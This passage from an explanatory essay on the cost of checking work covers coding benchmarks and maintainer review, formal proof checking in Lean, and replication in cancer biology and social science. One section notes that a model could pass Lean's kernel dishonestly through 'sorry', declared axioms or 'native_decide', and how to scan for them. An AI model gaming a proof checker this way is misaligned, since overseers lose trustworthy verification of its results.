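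The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the problems outside the audit, since models solved those more often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original solutions. But their acceptance only shows that one good solution exists, and the tests can still reject other good solutions.

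Passing the tests could be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the request didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each of these and judged 249 broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher put the number at 200. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. This was the fault the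 engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%.

The filter saved more than half of the human work, but nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks it let through, so the number of broken tasks it missed is unknown.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, may also reject code that passes good tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 problems, much as they would in their normal work. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change.

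The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes that another maintainer had already accepted. If those earlier decisions were right, the reviewers wrongly rejected almost a third of good work. The artificial setting may explain some of these rejections, because the issues were old and the reviewers didn't have their usual automatic checks. But the rejections also show that human review is a noisy measure of quality. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scored 50%.

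Even after this correction, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across all of the models' attempts, including those that failed the tests, the share accepted was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, or 35 points lower without the correction. Some of the refused changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, faults that tests are supposed to catch.

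METR also estimated the task length, measured in the time a human needs, at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success was based on tests and about 8 minutes when it was based on maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

The models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. They also had an advantage, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests. METR also assumed that any change that failed the hidden tests was bad. A small check supported this assumption, since the tests wrongly rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI's audit suggests that such mistakes are more common on the hard problems. If so, the true difference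 is smaller than 24 points. The finding that maintainers would reject half of the changes that passed doesn't depend on this assumption, though newer models may do better.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

With its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition tries to put a maintainer's judgment into automatic checks. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks and their grading rules, spending over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

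Some of the rules are ordinary tests. Others run the AI agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have detected the problem. Further rules limit which files the agent may change and how many lines. When a correct solution uses different names from those in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Another model grades style and design against written instructions. Each task's author also tries to write a wrong solution that passes, and then writes an unusual but correct one to check that it passes too.

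In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that sends only the first line of a multi-line warning through the new function and prints the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output can detect the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. This solution therefore fails the maintainer's rules.

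For many changes, forty hours of preparation for checking would be far more work than writing the code. It makes sense for a benchmark because many models attempt the same task. With 400 attempts, the preparation comes to six minutes per attempt. A company that needs each change only once can't spread the preparation like this, except for tests that remain useful after later changes.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, although this is a company's measurement of its own product. The benchmark's second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on this version, down from 54.6% on the previous one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%.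 Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%.

The share of changes that a maintainer would accept can be higher than these scores. A change that misses any essential requirement gets zero, and an acceptable one can still lose points for style.

Work on the benchmark also revealed mistakes by human reviewers. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition says its checks often exposed subtle faults in the accepted versions. One of its AI agents found a security hole in accepted code, which the company reported to the project.

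### The cost of human review

There is little good data on how long people take to review an AI-written change. METR asked its maintainers to record how long they took to review each change and to estimate how long they would have taken to write it themselves. The two times would give a checking ratio, but METR published neither.

An earlier METR experiment gives an indirect estimate of checking time. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. AI tools have improved a great deal since then. The developers also worked alongside the AI throughout, so someone seeing a finished change for the first time may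 need longer to understand it.

Suppose, though, that a review does take 11 minutes and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, so the review costs $11. The checking ratio is then 0.09 if a human wrote the change in two hours at the same wage, and 11 if an AI agent wrote it for $1. Reviewing a thousand such changes a day would take 23 people working full time.

Monperrus, a software researcher, concludes from this mismatch in speed that people shouldn't review AI-written code at all. Overloaded reviewers start to approve everything, Monperrus argues, so an AI system should do the checking too. Christian Catalini, an economist who co-wrote *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, disagrees. In an interview with Murray for *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini warns that two AI systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence. Catalini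 also worries about a shortage of human reviewers, because people learn to judge code through the entry-level work that AI is now taking over.

Monperrus is right that people can't read everything, but this doesn't show that AI reviewers catch enough. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests a middle course, in which AI screens the work first and people examine what it flags. To find out what the AI misses, people also have to examine a random sample of the work it passes. If they find no serious fault in a sample of 300 passed changes, the 3/n rule implies that fewer than about 1% of all passed changes have one, provided that the reviewers can recognise such faults.

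### Which properties are cheap to check?

The cost of checking software depends on the property in question:

| Property | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Right output on given inputs | Run tests | Someone has to supply the right answers |
| Old features still work | Run the old tests again | Features without tests go unchecked |
| Speed | Time the program | The timing tasks must resemble real use |
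| Security | Search for holes and attempt attacks | One missed hole may be enough |
| Maintainability | Ask an experienced maintainer | Maintainers disagree, and the harm comes later |
| Fitness for purpose | Let people use it | The specification itself may be wrong |

The first three take little work to check once the tests exist, because a computer can run the program and measure the result. Security takes a lot of work to check because it must hold for every input, including those an attacker chooses.

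Maintainability is how easily programmers can change code later. To test it directly, programmers would have to extend the code over several years and record how long each change took, which would cost much more than writing the code. Asking a maintainer for an opinion is quicker, but those opinions are subject to the disagreements that METR found.

To check fitness for purpose, the checker has to compare the program with what people need, not with the specification. If a hospital asks for a scheduling system and forgets to mention night shifts, tests written from the same specification will leave them out too, so a program can pass every test and still be unable to schedule night shifts.

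AI agents that build on one another's code can run thousands of tests after every step for a few cents, so they can catch many errors in the program's output before the next agent starts. Poor design passes these tests and stays in the code. For example, the `LOG_WARNING` shortcut works until a later agent changes where warnings go, and then most of each warning ends up in the wrong place. The failure first appears in that agent's work, even though its change may be correct.

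## How much does it cost to check a mathematical proof?

A test shows how a program behaves on one input, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. But a proof can contain mistakes, so someone has to check it. Mathematicians traditionally do this by reading one another's work. A computer can do it instead if the proof is written in a formal language with exact rules for every step.

To check a proof formally, someone has to translate the ordinary proof into a formal language, a computer has to run the check, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Running the check usually takes little computing. Translation used to take experts years, but AI systems have done it in days. Confirming the statement still requires someone who knows the subject.

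### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges, which fill about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that twelve referees worked on it for years until they gave up, exhausted. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission.

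The referees never certified the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), they checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But despite years of review, they missed an error in the most technically difficult part of the published proof. The error did not make the conjecture false, and Hales and five colleagues corrected it in 2010.

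AI-written proofs in ordinary prose are also hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warns that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Many recent AI proofs use one called Lean, which works like this:

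1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language. Every term in it has a definition that leads back to a few basic notions.
2. The author writes a proof, usually with commands that make Lean search for small steps automatically.
3. Lean expands this into a complete proof that spells out every inference.
4. A small program, the kernel, goes through the complete proof and accepts an inference only if it follows one of the permitted rules.
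5. If every inference passes, Lean stores the statement as a theorem, which later proofs can use.

Suppose Lean has the theorem that the square of an even number is even, and an author wants to use it to prove that 36 is even. The author has to apply the theorem to 6 and supply a proof that 6 is even. If the author supplies a proof that 8 is even instead, Lean's kernel rejects the argument, even though 36 is even.

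The checker therefore doesn't have to trust or understand the author. The search commands may have bugs and the author may be careless or dishonest, but whatever they produce still has to pass the kernel. HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Hales's project, has a kernel of a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. No other part of HOL Light can create a theorem. Experts have examined this kernel closely and formally verified it. The project also exported the main part of the Kepler proof and checked it with a second proof assistant, HOL Zero.

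Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing formal proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up a step, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again, so the mistake wastes only some computing time.

This holds only if the model can't get around the kernel, and a few features of Lean could let it do so. The word `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. Authors can also declare new axioms, and a dishonest author could declare the conjecture itself as an axiom. The command `native_decide` accepts the result of a calculation without the kernel repeating it. A program can quickly search for all three. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article about one release of formal proofs, reports that the ten main files contained none of them. The release also included what others need to recheck the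 proofs with an independent kernel.

### Running the check

A computer with an ordinary processor can check the main part of Flyspeck, Hales's project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, in about five hours. Replaying a recording of the finished inferences takes only forty minutes, because the computer doesn't have to search for them again.

The calculations take longer. The proof depends on nearly a thousand inequalities, and HOL Light carries out every addition and multiplication in them as a logical inference. This took about 5,000 processor-hours. Two other sets of calculations take less than a day each. At five cents per processor-hour, the whole check costs about $250. Hales estimates that the formal proof took 20 work-years to produce. At 2,000 hours a year and $60 an hour, that is $2.4 million, so the checking ratio is about 0.0001.

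Certificates saved some of the computing time. At one stage, the proof has to show that 43,078 systems of inequalities have no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5
- y ≥ 0

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is at most 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5 and shows that no x and y satisfy all four inequalities. Ordinary software can search for suitable multipliers, and the kernel only has to confirm the arithmetic. The search software doesn't have to be reliable, because wrong multipliers won't produce a contradiction. With the multipliers already available, checking all 43,078 systems took about 15 hours, or just over a second each.

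### The cost of translation

Most of the work in Flyspeck went into translating a proof into a form that a computer could check. Hales announced the project in 2003, and it finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of formal proof. Hales and Ferguson had worked on the original proof mainly from January 1994 to August 1998, which is at most about nine work-years for two people. The translation took roughly twice as much work as finding the proof.

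Much of that work went beyond translating the existing proof into formal language. The team had to formalise a lot of basic geometry and analysis that HOL Light didn't have yet. They also rewrote the proof and corrected hundreds of small errors. Hales recalls that until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics was always a better use of time than formalising the existing version.

Formal proofs about software took similar amounts of labour. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Its developers proved that its code meets a specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than four and a half hours of work per line of code.

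AI has made translating proofs into formal language much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. Claude's version has 13 million lines, about 26 times as many as Flyspeck, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

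In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely concentrated for long. The models found the proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean by the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on OpenAI's announcement. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture came 16 years after the original proof was announced.

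These comparisons exaggerate the effect of AI somewhat, because later projects can build on libraries of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Calendar time also doesn't measure the cost of computing, since an AI company can run many copies of a model at once.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost only for finding proofs. The tokens needed to solve ten open problems would have cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. This excludes preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help, and formalising the arguments, which the model did afterwards. If a referee paid $60 an hour spent 40 hours checking each proof, each check would cost $2,400, or 12 times as much as finding the proof, which is a strong reason to have a computer do the checking.

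Not every AI proof gets a formal version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a large selection of papers that OpenAI had released by early October. Only some had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?

Lean's kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the formal language. If that statement differs from the intended one, Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem without reporting an error, so someone has to compare the two statements.

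For the Kepler conjecture, this comparison is fairly short. The formal version describes a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with every two points at least 2 apart. It then makes this claim:

For every packing, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the points.

Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error of c/r that disappears as the sphere grows. The order of the words is essential. If the statement said "for every r ≥ 1, there is a number c" instead, c could depend on the sphere, and a large enough c would always work because any sphere contains finitely many points. The theorem would be trivially true of every packing, and a kernel would accept its short proof.

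The definitions matter as much as the statement. Hales and colleagues also proved basic facts about their definitions of π, square roots, distance and other terms to show that these had their usual meanings. At one point, two parts of the project used different definitions of a planar graph, a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and the team had to work out how they were related. They thought their greatest risk was a single statement they had translated by hand from Isabelle, the project's other proof assistant, into HOL Light.

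Formal statements sometimes contain small mistakes. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question is about sets of number bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of numbers, at most one for each base, that use only the digits 0 and 1 in that base.

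The Lean statement, from a public collection of formalised conjectures, required the total to be exactly 1, although a comment beside the code gave the right condition. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this stricter requirement, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. But 3, 4 and 5 give 13/12, so the formal theorem didn't cover them. The mathematician Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, reported the mistake on the Erdős Problems website. Aristotle then proved the corrected statement too. That statement was still easier than a related question from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, in which the numbers must also end in one or more zeros.

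A correct formal theorem can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres, with a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, and the Lean theorem doesn't include this.

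With software, even deciding what to prove can be hard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise the code of a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. The two, whose company does formal verification, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof applies only to a particular model of the program and a particular specification, and an AI system that writes both may leave out the same requirement from each. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

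Formal proofs are useful for work that builds on earlier results, as long as the statements are right. Flyspeck had groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh, and the statements of the lemmas served as the project's specification. Anyone could prove a lemma by any method, and the others could use it without reading the proof. A chain of AI workers could do the same. The kernel would check every step and catch faulty inferences, but a wrong definition would affect every later theorem that used it.

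### What the proofs about 123 libraries guarantee

A specification is easiest to confirm when the same short statement applies to many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described such a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, in which a small test program passes huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the library to see whether any makes it crash. Claude converted such tests into formal specifications and proved that no input up to a certain size could cause a failure.

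EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.

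No amount of testing could cover the same ground, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. But the guarantee has limits:

| The proofs cover | They don't cover |
|---|---|
| Inputs smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The code that the 239 test programs run | Other code in the same libraries |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that break no assertion |
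| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same code compiled for other processors |
| A single thread of execution | Errors that arise when several threads interact |
| A mathematical model of the processor and Linux | Differences between the model and a real machine |

For example, a library that reads dates could turn every 3 May into 5 March and still satisfy the proof, as long as it never crashed. To rule out such errors, somebody would have to specify what the library should do and then prove that the code meets that specification. The seL4 developers proved this stronger kind of property, so comparing their 20 person-years with the newer project overstates how much the effort has fallen.

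OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, a result closer to seL4's. The proof was possible partly because a precise standard already existed.

The proofs about the libraries total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program with 18,000 processor instructions. No person could read that much, so a kernel checks the proofs instead. Trying to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired code, so anyone running the old version is still exposed to the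 bug.

### Understanding and importance

A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. An OpenAI result in quantum computing came with a Lean proof, but the computer scientist Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that this doesn't provide any understanding. Yuen also complains that the paper presenting the result spends a long time on routine preparation and then introduces its central idea deep in the fourth section, as if it were obvious.

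OpenAI accepts that this work remains to be done. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to make sense of them. By November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, was reporting on a race among mathematicians to simplify AI proofs.

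Simplifying a proof can also be useful in practice. Mathematicians often reuse a proof's method on other problems, which they can't do if they know only that the theorem is true. An AI system might reuse the method without human help, but people would still need some understanding to judge whether the new problems are worth solving.

Conferences also have to decide which correct papers are interesting enough to present. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an AI check for mathematical rigour before they submitted papers for 2026. The organisers gave the results to the authors but not to the committee that selects papers.

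The 2027 rules go much further. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

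## How much does it cost to check an experimental result?

Confirming that a drug shrinks tumours requires observations, whereas a proof assistant can confirm a theorem without any. Someone has to treat animals and measure their tumours, and anyone who doubts the result may have to repeat the experiment.

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in Cancer Biology*, distinguish three ways to check a result, depending on how much of the original work the checker reuses:

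| Check | Data | Analysis | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Mistakes in calculating or reporting |
| Robustness check | Same | Other reasonable methods | Results that depend on one choice of method |
| Replication | New | Usually the same | Chance results and faults in the original data |

Suppose a team gives a drug to 20 mice, leaves 20 others untreated and reports that the treated mice had smaller tumours. To reproduce the result, a checker runs the team's code on the team's measurements. For a robustness check, the checker might leave out two mice that died early, or use a different statistical test. Either check may take only a few hours if the team has shared its data. But if the treated mice happened to have slow-growing tumours from the start, that accident will affect every analysis of the same data. Only a replication, which repeats the experiment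 with new mice, can test whether the drug shrinks tumours in animals outside the original sample.

Even a reproduction can be difficult. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they then had to work out which participants the authors had excluded and how the data had been cleaned.

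### Why a replication rarely costs less than the experiment

A replicator gets much less help from the original experiment than someone checking a Sudoku gets from the solver, who has already found the digits. In a cancer study, the new mice cost as much as the original ones, and their tumours take as long to grow.

A replication may also need more subjects than the original. The true difference between the treated and untreated groups, d, is measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much individuals typically vary. With n subjects in each group, chance alone makes the observed difference vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is its standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing.

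Power is the probability of a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, because the observed difference then falls below the cutoff of 1.96 standard errors only one time in five. If d is the true difference in standard deviations and n is the number of subjects per group, then d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n is about 16/d². An effect of half a standard deviation needs 64 subjects per group, and an effect half that size needs 256.

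Published effects are often too large, especially when they come from small studies. With 20 mice per group, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 0.62 standard deviations. If a drug's true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment this small has about a 16% chance of a significant result, and any such result is at least twice the true effect. A replicator who trusts a reported effect of 0.62 and aims for 80% power will use 42 mice per group, but will have only a 28% chance of detecting the true effect. Reaching 80% power would take 178 mice per group, about nine times as many as the original team used.

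The checking ratio looks lower if the cost of producing a result includes the failures that came before it. If a team spends $50,000 on each of ten ideas and one works, the result cost $500,000 to produce, and repeating the successful experiment for $50,000 gives a ratio of 0.1. But a result picked from ten attempts also needs checking more, because even if all ten ideas are wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one produces a significant result at the 5% level.

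Large effects cost less to check. An effect of one standard deviation takes only about 16 subjects per group.

### How much does one replication settle?

Suppose scientists test 1,000 claims, of which 10% are true. Each experiment has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. The scientists then repeat every experiment that gave a positive result, with the same power and false-positive rate.

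| Claims | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims tested | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Positive result | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Positive result, then a successful replication | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| Positive result, then a failed replication | 16 | 42.75 | 27% |

A successful replication is strong evidence here, but a failed one still leaves a 27% chance that the claim is true. A second failure lowers this to 7%. A replication with 80% power also wrongly rejects a fifth of true claims, which is a high rate for such an expensive check.

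These figures depend heavily on how plausible the claims were initially. If half of the claims are true, a positive result is right 94% of the time, and a claim that gets a positive result but then fails one replication still has a 77% chance of being true.

The difference between 64% and 97% matters most for work that relies on several results. If a project needs five independent findings to be true and each is supported by only one positive experiment, the chance that all five are true is 11%. If each finding also has one successful replication, the chance is 84%.

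The arithmetic also assumes that the two experiments go wrong independently and that everyone accepts the outcome, but scientists may dispute it. The New York Times (2026) describes a dispute over the age of Monte Verde, an ancient hunting camp in Chile. Archaeologists discovered the camp in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago, far earlier than other evidence of people in the Americas. An independent team repeated the study almost fifty years later and concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers reject the new dates, so settling the question will probably take more work.

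### The cancer biology project

Between 2013 and 2020, the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, and Science Exchange, a company that connects researchers with laboratories for hire, tried to repeat experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. The papers were published from 2010 to 2012, most of them in the *Nature* and *Cell* families of journals. The two organizations planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50.

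| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Planned | 193 |
| Plan passed peer review | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

More than half of the experiments dropped out before any laboratory work. None of the 193 descriptions was complete enough for the replicators to write a protocol without asking the original authors. Some papers left out how many cells to inject into each mouse, or the days on which to take measurements. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they didn't reply or gave no help. For 68% of the experiments, the replicators could get no data beyond what the paper contained.

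The replicators also needed materials that no company sold. One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the institutions still hadn't finalised the legal agreement to transfer it. The replicators eventually remade the plasmid themselves.

Experiments that reached the laboratory often didn't work as described. Of the 76 that started, 51 needed changes to a protocol that experts had already reviewed, and the replicators made all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51. In one experiment, the mice were supposed to develop tumours but didn't. In another, the replicators had to see tumour cells glow before they could give the drug. The tumours grew, but the replicators couldn't detect the glow until they had selected brighter cells and run a pilot study to work out the timing.

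The whole process took an average of 197 weeks, or almost four years. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, designing the experiments 30, peer review of the plans 19, preparation 12, analysis and writing 24, and peer review of the results 22.

Errington and colleagues' project spent $1,524,640 on 29 replication studies, or $52,574 each, more than twice the original budget of $25,000 per paper. Their paper gives the final cost as about $53,000 per experiment, but the appendix shows that this is the average per study, and each study covered an average of three planned experiments. Divided among the 50 completed experiments, the spending comes to about $30,500 each. None of these figures includes administration, donated materials or the discounts that some laboratories gave.

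The project reports no costs for the original experiments, so a checking ratio can't be calculated from its figures. Repeating the laboratory work probably cost more than doing it the first time. The plans for animal experiments called for an average of 30 animals, compared with 24 in the originals, and the replicators spent months working out details that the original teams already knew. But checking may have cost much less than the full original research, including ideas that failed.

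Errington and colleagues argue that $53,000 may be modest compared with what other laboratories lose by building on an unreliable result. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 36% of positive results are false, and a replication exposes 95% of those. As a rough estimate, a $53,000 check at these rates pays for itself if the follow-on work would cost more than about $155,000, assuming that exposing a false result saves that whole cost. The real threshold is higher, because some true results will fail the check and people will wrongly abandon them.

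### Why the failures were ambiguous

The 50 completed experiments tested 158 separate effects. On average, the effects were 85% smaller than in the original papers. Replication can be judged by several criteria, and 46% of the effects passed more of them than they failed. Original positive results replicated 40% of the time, and original findings of no effect 80% of the time.

An experiment that nobody could complete provides even less evidence about the original claim. One of the papers reported that a brain tumour shrinks when the blood-vessel cells that developed from it are killed. To test this, the replicators needed at least 80% of their cancer cells to show activity from an added gene. They tried new cells, new plasmids and the original team's suggestions, but never reached 80%, and they stopped because costs kept rising, leaving the claim untested.

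Errington and colleagues give several possible reasons for such failures. Something unnoticed may have distorted the original experiment and made its result wrong. The replicators may have departed from the protocol without realising it, or the paper may have left out an essential step. The effect may also depend on a condition that nobody has identified. Unlike a rejection by Lean's kernel, which means that the proof has a faulty step, a failed replication therefore doesn't establish that the original work was wrong.

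Experts also judge a replication differently once they know how it turned out. One study tested a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The replication team couldn't get all of the original cell lines, and the reviewers of the plan didn't object to using others from the same disease. After the team found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells might explain the result and asked the team to call it inconclusive. The team refused. The reviewers' explanation may be right, but testing it would take another experiment.

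### SCORE and the social sciences

Experiments on living cells and animals may be unusually hard to repeat. SCORE, a larger project on the social and behavioural sciences funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

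*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers. 55.1% of the claims replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The rate is 49.3% when the claims are weighted so that each paper counts equally.

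Whether a replication counts as a success depends a great deal on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose an original study reports a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10. The replication passes the usual standard because its result is statistically significant and in the same direction. But it fails a criterion that requires the two studies to agree on the size of the effect, because its 95% confidence interval, about 0.04 to 0.16, excludes the original figure.

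In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A study needs about 123 people to have 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.25, and about 780 to detect one of 0.10. The typical SCORE replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting the effect the original study reported, which takes about 330 people if the original correlation was 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only a 44% chance of detecting it.

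More than half of the claims can therefore be true even when only about half replicate. In the example of the 1,000 claims, 64% of the positive results are true but only 53% replicate. Tyner and colleagues also expected some decline because they replicated only positive results, which are more likely than others to have been helped by chance.

Other teams in SCORE carried out the two cheaper kinds of check:

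| Check | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 | 54% reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness check | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | 164 | 49% replicated by the usual standard |

For the robustness checks, at least five analysts worked independently on each paper. They often reached the same conclusion as the paper but estimated a different effect size. Only 34% of their analyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

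The reproduction figure probably overstates how reproducible the literature is, because the original data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the team looked at. When authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, compared with 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

SCORE also found that these measures of credibility are only weakly related to one another, so the results of the cheap checks are a poor guide to the results of the expensive ones. A successful reproduction shows that the original calculations were correct, but it is little evidence of whether the effect will appear in new data.

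### Can a forecast replace a replication?

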